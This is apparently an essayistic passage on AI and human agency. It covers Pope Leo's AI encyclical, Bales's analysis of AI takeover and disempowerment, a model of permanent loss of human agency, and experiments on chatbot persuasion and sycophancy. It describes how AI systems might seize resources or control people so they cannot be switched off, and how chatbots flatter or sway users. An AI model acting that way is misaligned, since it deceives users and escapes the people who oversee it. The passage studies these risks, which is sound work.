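A man of 78 has had a stroke. The hospital has too few places for rehabilitation, so it uses a program that predicts how much each patient would benefit, and his score is low. Scoring him may not dehumanise him if the score predicts better than doctors do, and if a doctor explains it to him, listens and can overrule it. The hospital is then trying to do the most good for a group of patients that includes him. The older method, in which a doctor decided without a score, might have been worse. A doctor who looks down on heavy drinkers might have turned him away after a glance at his notes, which would clearly be treating him as less than human. A well-built score could have protected him from that.

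Much depends on what the score measures. Leo told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences on 24 September 2026 that every technology reflects "a particular understanding of the human person" (Catholic Culture, *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change*). If the designers ranked patients by their chance of returning to work, the program would favour the productive over the old, which he condemned in Paris the next day. If they ranked patients by their chance of walking and talking again, his objection would be much weaker. Either way, the doctor is the person most likely to lose an ability, because she gets less practice at making such judgements herself.

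A newspaper columnist used to spend two days on each article. Now he gives a chatbot a topic, picks the argument he likes best from the five it offers, and goes swimming. His readers are satisfied and he is happier than before. Nobody is using him against his will or regards him as less than human. Eisikovits would still say that he is losing something essential, and so might Kant, who thought that people have a duty to themselves to develop their talents. A liberal would answer that the choice is his to make. He may use his free afternoons better than most columnists use theirs. Jonas would consider his choice serious only if nearly everyone made it and nobody could go back.

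The encyclical itself may be a milder case. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, thinks that AI very likely wrote large parts of it. He relies on analyses by two other writers, one of whom names Claude as the most likely assistant. Authorship is hard to establish from style. Even if he is right, the pope and his advisers may have done their own thinking, which the columnist no longer does, and used AI for the prose.

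These cases also show that two of the ideas conflict. If a person's worth does not depend on what they can do, as Leo told UNESCO, the columnist is as human as he was before. Saying that he has become less human by losing his judgement ranks people by their abilities. Someone who applied that ranking to people with dementia or a severe intellectual disability would be doing what Haslam describes, denying them full humanity because they seem childlike or irrational. A critic can avoid this by saying that the columnist's life has lost something valuable but his standing as a person has not changed. This claim is more careful but weaker, because it makes his loss resemble the loss of a friendship or of good health, which can be very serious but seldom wrongs anybody when a person brings it on himself.

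### Whether the idea needs a fixed human nature

Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) disputes the idea that there is a human essence to lose, which talk of dehumanisation seems to assume. Bostrom argues that the nature evolution gave us includes a readiness for murder, cheating and racism, so we shouldn't keep a trait just because it is natural. People have also changed enormously since they were hunter-gatherers, and most of us are glad of it. On this view, those who call the comfortable future dehumanised are mistaking their own habits for permanent features of human life.

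The objection barely weakens the idea of using people as tools, which requires only that people have their own aims and that others can override them. It does not affect Haslam, who describes the qualities people grant or deny to one another and takes no position on what human beings essentially are. It is a stronger objection to Eisikovits, but he could replace "essential to being human" with "important to almost everyone who has it" and keep most of his argument.

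Jonas's view is the most vulnerable, because it depends on knowing which lives are genuinely human. He thought we discover this through fear. We seldom notice what we value until we imagine losing it, and when we recoil from a possible future we learn something about what it lacks. This is partly right, since many people understand why they care about governing themselves only after reading *Brave New World*. But people have also recoiled from many changes that turned out well. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would ruin people's memories. Fear can suggest what is worth protecting, but we need further argument to show that the fear is justified.

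### Whether the idea is too vague to guide policy

A government cannot forbid dehumanisation as such, because officials and companies would never agree on what the word covers. This complaint about vagueness partly applies to the encyclical. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) notes that Pope Leo mentions new taxes and the sharing of wealth without giving specifics.

The idea is clear enough for lawmakers to use, though, once its meanings are separated. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who get jobs through apps, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss them. A similar rule would help the picker, provided the human does more than approve whatever the software proposes. A hospital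 could help the patient by publishing what its score measures and letting doctors overrule it. No comparable rule exists for the columnist, and a free society probably shouldn't want one.

In a paragraph that Häggström quotes with approval, Pope Leo also argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". He calls for open debate about the values that developers build in, and for political involvement "capable of slowing things down". He does not specify who should have the power to slow things down or what should trigger it, so his proposal is still far from a law. But legislators can use his argument to test any alignment scheme, by asking whether the people who will live with its values had a part in choosing them.

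### The missing extinction

People who worry about extinction most often criticise Leo for leaving it out of the encyclical. The Transformer critic finds the encyclical dated, like a 2022 article on AI ethics, with its attention to biased algorithms and water use. It does not discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. The critic adds that the Vatican did better in *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 document that discussed both. Häggström praises much of the encyclical but calls the omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging work, because it implies that the danger is too remote to deserve serious attention.

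Häggström traces the gap to paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems only imitate some functions of human intelligence. Leo says they have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and "do not understand what they produce". Häggström suggests that someone who believes this may easily conclude that such systems could never challenge humanity. He thinks the belief is mistaken, but finds it more coherent in a pope than in secular critics. Those critics argue that AI is merely statistics, but by the same reasoning the brain is merely atoms. Leo can answer this objection by saying that human beings also have souls.

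A machine can do harm without wanting or feeling anything, so even if Leo is right about souls, that doesn't settle whether AI is safe. Leo himself gives a reason for caution in paragraph 98, where he writes that even the designers of AI systems have only a limited understanding of how they work and that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

Pope Leo gave speeches in September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's warning were widely reported. He told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences of "new dangers to security and international peace" and urged leaders to govern wisely. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) uses the word "apocalypse" in its headline but not in its quotations from him. The dangers he named could include AI-guided weapons and war between states, which are grave, but far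 less so than a superintelligence escaping human control. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, told Reuters that the technology could bring "societal changes that are very hard to predict". Benanti had earlier warned, in Transformer, against developing superintelligence without enough oversight.

The next day, in France, the pope spoke again about how people live with machines. That morning he warned President Emmanuel Macron about a "paradise of machines" invading daily life, and then at UNESCO he asked that new technologies not become an instrument "of domination and injustice". According to Stanciuc, the speech was about human dignity, truth and the protection of children. The reported remarks from the two days contain nothing about human extinction or a superintelligence beyond anyone's control, so they are not an answer to Häggström or the Transformer critic.

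Leo has not publicly compared extinction with dehumanisation, so nobody can cite him as judging dehumanisation to be as bad or worse. This does not weaken his case against using people as tools, which holds however capable the machines become.

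## Human agency and what it is to lose it

Writers on AI use *human agency* to mean the ability of people, individually or together, to form their own aims and act on them effectively. People usually lose some of this say over what happens to them when others use them as tools, look down on them or let them lose their skills. A person can lose agency while their people as a whole keeps it, or the reverse.

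### One person's agency and a whole people's

A woman who wants to open a bakery is exercising agency only if the aim is her own, she is able to pursue it, and she has real options. The aim would hardly be her own if a chatbot had spent a year steering her towards it because its maker sells baking equipment. Pursuing it takes some money, some skill and the ability to stick to a plan. And if baking is the only work left in town, she has not really chosen it, even if she enjoys it.

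Philosophers use the term *autonomy* when they discuss how people form and pursue aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the usual requirements into *authenticity*, which means that a person's desires and values are in some sense her own, and *competency*, which covers rational thought, self-control and freedom from serious self-deception. The encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself does not guarantee having more options, so options have to be considered separately. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will stay there for life. He has enough food and a sound mind, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear.

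*Collective agency* is a people's ability to steer its institutions and correct them when they go wrong. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) describes several ways citizens control a government. They choose who holds office, they challenge decisions through the courts, the media and public protest, and they impose rules that make officials easier to challenge or replace. A country that kept its elections but lost its independent courts and journalists would have much less collective agency.

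The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example of people who have personal choice but no collective control. An empire has complete authority over a colony but rarely uses it, so the colonists live much as they please. They have no political rights, and the empire could start interfering tomorrow. Joseph Priestley made this point about the American colonies in 1769, arguing that a power that can compel people to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last. When the colonists in the example win independence, their own government passes more laws than the empire did, so each of them has slightly fewer choices, but together they have gained a good deal of collective agency. In a more extreme case, a community regulates its members' lives in minute detail by rules that everyone knows. If the members made those rules together and can change them, they have plenty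 of collective agency but almost no individual agency.

AI could weaken democratic control while leaving people personally free, or the reverse. In one town, everyone might have an AI assistant that helps them start businesses and learn languages, while a company's software sets the town's budget and no vote can change it. In another, the residents might vote every year, after real argument, to let software assign their jobs, homes and holidays. Someone who looked only at personal freedom, or only at democracy, would find little wrong in one of these towns.

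### Why a gain for AI need not be a loss for people

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, while *power-over* is the ability to get someone else to do what they would not otherwise do. People who discuss powerful AI often assume that humans must lose whatever power AI gains, and Bales thinks this assumption confuses the two.

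Illegitimate power over someone always involves a loss for that person, but power-to, the ability to achieve one's goals, can grow without anyone losing. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more than before, and the cured patients can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computers and energy are useful for almost any goal. This reason concerns power-to, so it does not imply that people must lose anything.

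To show that they would, we have to say what they would lose, and Bales distinguishes three possibilities. *Domination* means being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who decides who plays where has power over the team, but she does not dominate the players if they have agreed to this and it serves their interests. *Incapacitation* means losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The people of the comfortable future are disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated, and it is less clear whether anything dominates them.

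An AI system could still use its power to disempower people, by taking resources they need or by controlling them so that they work for it and cannot switch it off. This risk depends largely on whether some systems have *broadly scoped* goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. For example, a system told to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, might have a use for the world's farmland, while a trading system that has to give advice on one trade within the next minute has none.

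Bales argues that control over people makes sense for an AI system only in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. A system far above that level might have no reason to control anyone, though it could still take the resources people live on. An AI system would also have to gain more from force than from trade, and countries often find it cheaper to buy goods from their neighbours than to conquer them. In one of his scenarios, AI systems build a civilisation across the galaxy while people keep most of Earth's resources and live well there. These people may have lost nothing that humans ever had, but they have no say in most of what civilisation becomes.

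Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible if some very strong assumptions hold, and that the case for those assumptions is still speculative. His doubts concern *takeover*, in which AI systems seize power. He mentions, but leaves aside, the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. People could lose influence that way without any system seeking power, as each office hands a few decisions to a narrow program until nobody is left who could run the whole. Bales's doubts about takeover therefore don't yet give us reason to think that a gradual loss of influence is equally unlikely.

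### Delegating a decision and losing it

People let surgeons, accountants and dishwashers act for them every day, which usually makes them freer. People who delegate in this way keep their agency as long as they can still notice errors, refuse, and take the decision back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. She can't open the cupboard tonight, but she set the terms and can have the key back by tomorrow evening, so Bob is still acting on her instructions. If he ignored them and kept the key for good, she would lose control of the cupboard, even though it would be no more firmly locked than before.

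People can lose the ability to refuse even when every formal step remains in place. In *别只问AI会不会毁灭人类* ("Don't just ask whether AI will destroy humanity"), the Chinese essayist 观潮 (2026) imagines software that defines the problem, filters the information, produces the options and ranks the risks before a person clicks "approve". The person still signs, but the real decision has already been made. 观潮 wants people to be able to ask why the software defined the problem as it did, to propose options it left out, and to pause it or make it start again. 观潮 thinks the ability to say no is lost first, and that this loss is the hardest to notice.

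Reversing a decision can be difficult even when people agree that something is wrong. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About*, an essay that predicts "human domestication" rather than extinction, compares AI to the American highways that destroyed some city neighbourhoods. Public money is now available to remove the most damaging highways, but removing them is hard because so many people depend on them. The essay predicts that AI will become similarly hard to remove because it will do so much good and have so many defenders.

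A patient under anaesthetic keeps her agency even though she cannot notice a mistake, refuse the next cut or take over the operation, because she agreed beforehand, other people in the room can spot an error, and she will wake up. The test for agency should therefore cover the whole arrangement over time, including anyone who keeps watch on the person's behalf. Those watchers have to be within reach, since a benefits officer who can overrule the software does not help claimants who never get to speak to him.

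The lawyer who lets a chatbot run his work and his marriage can ignore its advice whenever he likes, but he may no longer be able to tell when it is bad. Experiments on chatbot users have begun to measure this kind of loss. In the comfortable future, people can still notice a bad plan, as the woman who objects to the building work does, and voters can still legally refuse it. But the last few governments that ignored the systems did badly, which suggests that people can no longer govern well without them. In practice, then, the voters have lost most of the decisions that they formally only delegated.

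### How much agency, and for how long

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish how much agency people have now from whether they will lose it permanently. H is effective human agency at a particular time, on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). Q is the probability that people avoid permanently losing their agency once a hazardous process is under way, whether they keep it throughout or regain it later. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − Q.

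H and Q can differ widely, as some made-up figures show. Suppose a flood ruins the capital of a small country, and parliament lets an AI system run the budget, the hospitals and the courts for two years with no right of appeal. H drops to 0.2. But the law expires on a fixed date, the judges and officials stay on the payroll and practise their old jobs every month, and the country keeps its own records. The chance that people never regain control is perhaps 3%, so Q is 0.97.

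The country next door had no flood. Its ministers consult an AI system on everything but overrule it about one time in three, so H is fairly high, at 0.7. Over ten years, though, the civil service has stopped training analysts, and the firm that supplies the system now holds the only usable records. When the treasury tried to work without the system for a week, pensions went unpaid. The chance of permanent loss has risen from 5% to 60%, so Q has fallen from 0.95 to 0.4, while H has barely changed. Protests will probably break out only in the flooded country, although its neighbour is in far more danger.

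Nobody can yet measure either quantity. Sienicki and Sienicki describe H as conceptual shorthand and leave open how influence is distributed among people. That is a large gap, because a dictatorship might score well on H just by having a human in charge, and Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control differs from a democracy losing it. Q is hard to estimate because a long wait does not prove that a loss is permanent. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and they had still not recovered their independence in 1980, but all three were independent again by the end of 1991.

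The distinction also affects how people should add up the risks. Sienicki and Sienicki count three permanent outcomes as existential: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Their total is:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q<sub>cat</sub>) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q<sub>cat</sub> is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes after an AI-related catastrophe. They give no estimates, but if, for example, the catastrophe has a 10% chance and Q<sub>cat</sub> is 0.8, it contributes 2 percentage points to the risk of at least one of these outcomes. If there is also a 3% chance that people lose their agency gradually and permanently without any catastrophe, the total risk is 5%, and someone who looked only at catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

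### Whether the loss matters if people live better

In the comfortable future, agency falls while welfare rises. Someone who cares only about welfare may see nothing to regret.

The most practical reply is that people without influence cannot protect their welfare. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people's interests are safe only when they are able and willing to stand up for them. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He thought that elections and a free press give governments a strong reason to act early. Comfort that depends on someone else's goodwill is less secure, especially if governments come to need people's work and taxes less. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence adds to the worry. But on this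 view agency matters only as protection, so people who could rely on an AI system for ever would lose nothing by giving it up.

Pettit's objection would apply even to a system that never misbehaved. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors you do not want to go through. Pettit adds that if a doorkeeper could shut any door at will, you get through only because he lets you, even if he never shuts one. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. The traditional example is the slave of a kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if freedom meant only being left alone, a slave would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and please him. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

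Pettit's *tough-luck test* for public decisions applies to the woman who objects to the building plan. Pettit thinks people who dislike a law should be able to put it down to bad luck, because they share equally in control over those who made it. She could see a town council's decision that way, since she might help to vote the council out. The AI system's answer may be more favourable to her than the council's would have been, but she has no control over whatever produced it.

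Pettit's theory may not cover her case, though, because a dominator has to be an agent, such as a person, a company or a state. If a company directs the AI systems, it dominates her, and if the systems have aims of their own, perhaps they do. But the arrangement may have grown out of millions of small decisions, with nobody in charge. Pettit does not regard impersonal change as domination in itself. Languages, for example, drift without anyone choosing it, and he finds it implausible that speakers ought to take charge of the process. He does object to impersonal arrangements that put some people in others' power, and he holds that people who are incapable of taking an option are not even candidates for freedom in that choice. He could therefore say that the woman and her neighbours lack a capacity they ought to have, but not that they are dominated.

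Others think self-direction is good in itself. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it is not the best way in itself. Most parents would object if a program named their baby, even with excellent evidence that the child would like the name, because they want to choose it themselves. Hardly anyone wants to choose the voltage of their sockets, so the value of self-direction must vary with the decision. It seems greatest when people are deciding what to aim for, and smallest when they only want something to work.

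### A machine, a drug and a gentle despot

Three famous thought experiments involve people who are content but seem to have lost something. The philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse a lifetime in it, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. That refusal is a problem for the view that only felt happiness matters. The example is less useful for understanding agency, because Nozick lets the users out every two years to choose their next experiences. They keep more control than the people of the comfortable future, although those people have real friends and real dinners.

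We may also be reluctant to enter the machine partly because we prefer the life we already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay.

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is about people whose aims are not their own. The state grows them in bottles, stunts the lower castes before birth and plays recordings in the nursery to teach children to love the lives it has planned for them. As adults they have easy work, plenty of sex and a drug called soma. They can nearly always do what they want, so they would have a high degree of agency under a definition that ignored how people form their aims. A handful of World Controllers run everything, so the novel illustrates domination clearly but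 is a poor guide to a society where nobody is in control. Some of our revulsion is surely at the stunting of embryos rather than the loss of self-government.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild and watchful government that sees to its citizens' pleasures and manages their affairs until they hardly need to think. It softens and guides their wills rather than breaking them. They still vote, but they leave their dependence only long enough to choose their master. This is much closer to the comfortable future than anything in Nozick or Huxley, because it involves no drug, caste or illusion.

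Tocqueville also gives a reason to expect individual and collective agency to decline together. He thought that people who had given up running their own lives would choose their rulers badly. His gentle despotism should therefore trouble even those who care only about welfare. If the government never made a mistake, the only objection left would be that adults should not live as permanent children. Many people believe this, but the example does not prove it to those who do not.

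### Choosing a kindly guide

People may reasonably and knowingly choose benevolent guidance. A nun takes a vow of obedience, and a patient with no interest in medicine asks the doctor to decide. Reath (1998) notes in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that the usual accounts of autonomy allow people to take on binding obligations after critical reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy adds that if we insist that nobody who freely submits to another's authority can be autonomous, we risk reserving the word for ways of life we approve of. If AI advice had proved better than human judgement on hospitals, schools and wars for twenty years, voting to follow it might be a wise use of a people's agency.

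In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) goes further and defends domination by the right kind of ruler. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had used Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would leave us in the position of pets, because it could always interfere with us if it wished. Luck replies that the same reasoning would oblige us to hope that God does not exist. He then imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten it. A superintelligence could prevent the massacre only if it were able to act against human interests. Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much as we can have while leaving someone able to step in for the right reasons. He adds that parents rightly have this kind of power over their children.

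Most people already accept, in the case of the police, that freedom may have to give way when other lives are at stake. The massacre supports that principle, but it does not show that people do better under guidance in their own affairs. Good parents try to make themselves unnecessary, whereas Tocqueville complained that the gentle despot he described would keep people in childhood. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

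Unlike the people of the comfortable future, the nun can leave her convent, and her vow binds no one else. A people that hands over its decisions for good also binds those who voted against doing so and everyone born later. These later generations may be perfectly content, and a defender of guidance will take this as a kind of consent. The usual answer is that their contentment is an *adaptive preference*, which people form because their options have shrunk. The philosopher Jon Elster explored the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

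Berlin used a similar idea to argue against the view that people are unfree only when something prevents them from doing what they want. Pettit traces this view to Thomas Hobbes. If it were right, a prisoner who longed to escape could free himself by learning to enjoy prison life. Pettit calls this objection devastating, and it does show that contented people can be unfree.

It is harder to say whether contented people can be badly off. Everyone adapts to some extent. A man who moves to Leeds because he cannot find work in London, and comes to love Leeds, has not deceived himself. Asking people to reflect on their preferences may not show whether those preferences are distorted, because whatever distorted them could have distorted the reflection too. A better sign is whether people would keep the preference if the alternative became available again. The man in Leeds will find out if someone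 offers him a job in London. People who can still refuse an AI system's guidance and go back to making their own decisions can find out too, so their choice to keep following it deserves respect. The contentment of people who can no longer do either is much weaker evidence that they are well off.

The preference for self-government could be adaptive too. No society has ever had a guardian that was both wise and reliable, so people may have learned to value running their own lives partly because they had no better choice. The best judges of whether self-government is preferable to good guidance would be people who had lived under such guidance for years and were still able to give it up.

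## Manipulation, reliance on AI and the weakening of judgement

The lawyer who lets a chatbot run his marriage could lose his judgement in several ways. The company behind the chatbot might take money from a chain of divorce firms and instruct the system to steer unhappy husbands towards them. The system might also tell him he is right in every quarrel, because its developers trained it on users' ratings and users like to hear that. Even if the advice is excellent, he might be unable to write an apology himself after three years of copying out the chatbot's.

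A company that takes money to steer husbands who use its AI is plainly at fault, and so are the firms that pay it. If the AI flatters a husband, its developers are closer to negligent. They did not set out to mislead him, but they decide what to reward in training, and researchers had shown by 2023 that training on human ratings can encourage flattery. If he gets out of practice at writing apologies, that may be nobody's fault, since he is an adult who would rather not write them. An employer who makes staff use AI and gives them no time to practise without it is more to blame, because the staff had no choice.

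### Where argument ends and manipulation begins

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. An estate agent manipulates a hesitant buyer with a lie if he invents another couple who are coming to see the house, whereas telling her about a real couple gives her a fact to weigh. He could also manipulate her with the truth. Suppose he knows that her family lost their home when she was a child, and he brings up accurate facts about evictions whenever she questions the price, so that fear will stop her thinking about it.

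An appeal to emotion is not always manipulative. A charity worker who describes a hungry child makes people feel pity, which is a reasonable response to hunger. Manipulation also doesn't have to be secret. A friend who sulks until you cancel your holiday is manipulating you even if you both know it. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits some cases but excludes this one.

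The definition used here does not require intent, so a flattering chatbot can manipulate the lawyer even though nobody meant it to. Some people would reserve the word for deliberate acts, which would affect whom we blame but not the harm to his marriage.

### How far chatbots move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The experiment's three rounds covered 19 models and 707 issues and produced 76,977 responses, from 42,357 people according to the published version. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's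 side than a control group. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5.

Access to personal data, which many people fear AI will exploit to persuade them, made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Models that knew a participant's opinions, and in some versions their age and politics too, gained less than half a point on average. Telling the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence helped more, moving people 10.6 points, against 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and they found no clear benefit from interaction. Hackenburg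 and colleagues' chatbots, however, were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and their much larger sample gives this result more weight.

Voters' choices of candidate seem harder to change than their views on policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Americans to talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports a sample of more than 2,300 people and a shift of 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was largest among people who opposed the model's candidate, with likely Trump voters moving 3.9 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025)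 describes this as about four times the effect of an average political advert in earlier elections. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later, as did 36% to 42% of the effect on policy views in the British study. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had researched them in advance and could win £1,000. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points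 to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The models could also persuade people to give money. In one experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either a model or a professional fundraiser whose firm had worked for the charity. The model raised almost 15 pence more per person than the fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

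These results show that a single conversation can change what people think and do, but that most of the change wears off. They are weaker evidence about elections, because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk about politics, and those in the American study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Many voters would end such a conversation after two messages. But people who use a chatbot every day might encounter the same slant hundreds of times, and following up on one conversation doesn't measure the effect of such repeated exposure.

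### A voter and thirty-seven claims

Suppose a voter opposes a new rail line and asks a campaign's chatbot why she should support it. In 15 minutes the chatbot makes 37 factual claims, about the average for an unrestricted model in the 2026 experiments. She enjoys the conversation, feels she has learned a lot, and changes her mind. Several of the claims are false, but she cannot tell which. It is hard to say whether the campaign has persuaded her or manipulated her.

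There is a good case for calling it persuasion, because the chatbot gave her reasons and nobody threatened her or played on a private fear. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* reports that both 2025 studies attribute the effect more to the build-up of factual claims than to psychological manipulation. Most of the claims were also true, with 81% rated accurate in the British experiments.

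However, people seem to respond to the number of claims whether or not they are true. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Arguing from information can also make a model less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to argue this way, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, though, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

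Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a long list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to this voter. In either case she is reasoning, though partly from false information. But she might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The campaign would then be manipulating her by exploiting a mental shortcut, even if all 37 claims were true. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

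Researchers might be able to test whether the argument persuaded her by giving her the transcript a week later, with the false claims crossed out, and asking whether she still supports the line. If she does, the argument probably persuaded her. Whatever she answers, a campaign that uses a chatbot it knows is often wrong is at fault for being careless with the truth.

### Flattery that nobody ordered

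Researchers call a chatbot *sycophantic* when it agrees with its users or praises them more than they deserve. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Reddit users can be harsh, so some of those writers may have deserved support, but probably not half of them.

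The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, but they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

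That comparison probably exaggerates the harm from flattery. According to the preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) told the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Because nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people smug and how much from scolding making them contrite. The researchers also deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some people who refused to apologise may not have been at fault.

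In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The neutral chatbot set out several points of view without taking sides. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

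Several of the feared effects did not appear. Users of the flattering chatbot spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and were no less humble about their own opinions. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, talking to a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a quarrel more, or make them less likely to consider that person's side. This gives some reason to doubt the most alarming reading of the earlier study but does not refute that reading, because the lawyer could accept that his wife has a point and still refuse to apologise.

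Companies may find it hard to sell a chatbot that flatters less. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, most often because it seemed to understand them best. But Cheng and colleagues found that people called the flattering chatbot fair and objective about as often as they did the critical one. Someone who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion has not agreed to be flattered, so preferring the flattering chatbot does not make users share the blame for it. Developers are in a much better position to know the difference.

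### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments cannot show how often such things happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that gave the researchers summaries and kept individual users' words private. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

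They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. This differs from losing influence over one's life or society. A president who starts a war because of a chatbot's false report is disempowered in this sense. The woman in the comfortable future is not, because she understands the building plan, dislikes it and says so, even though she can change nothing.

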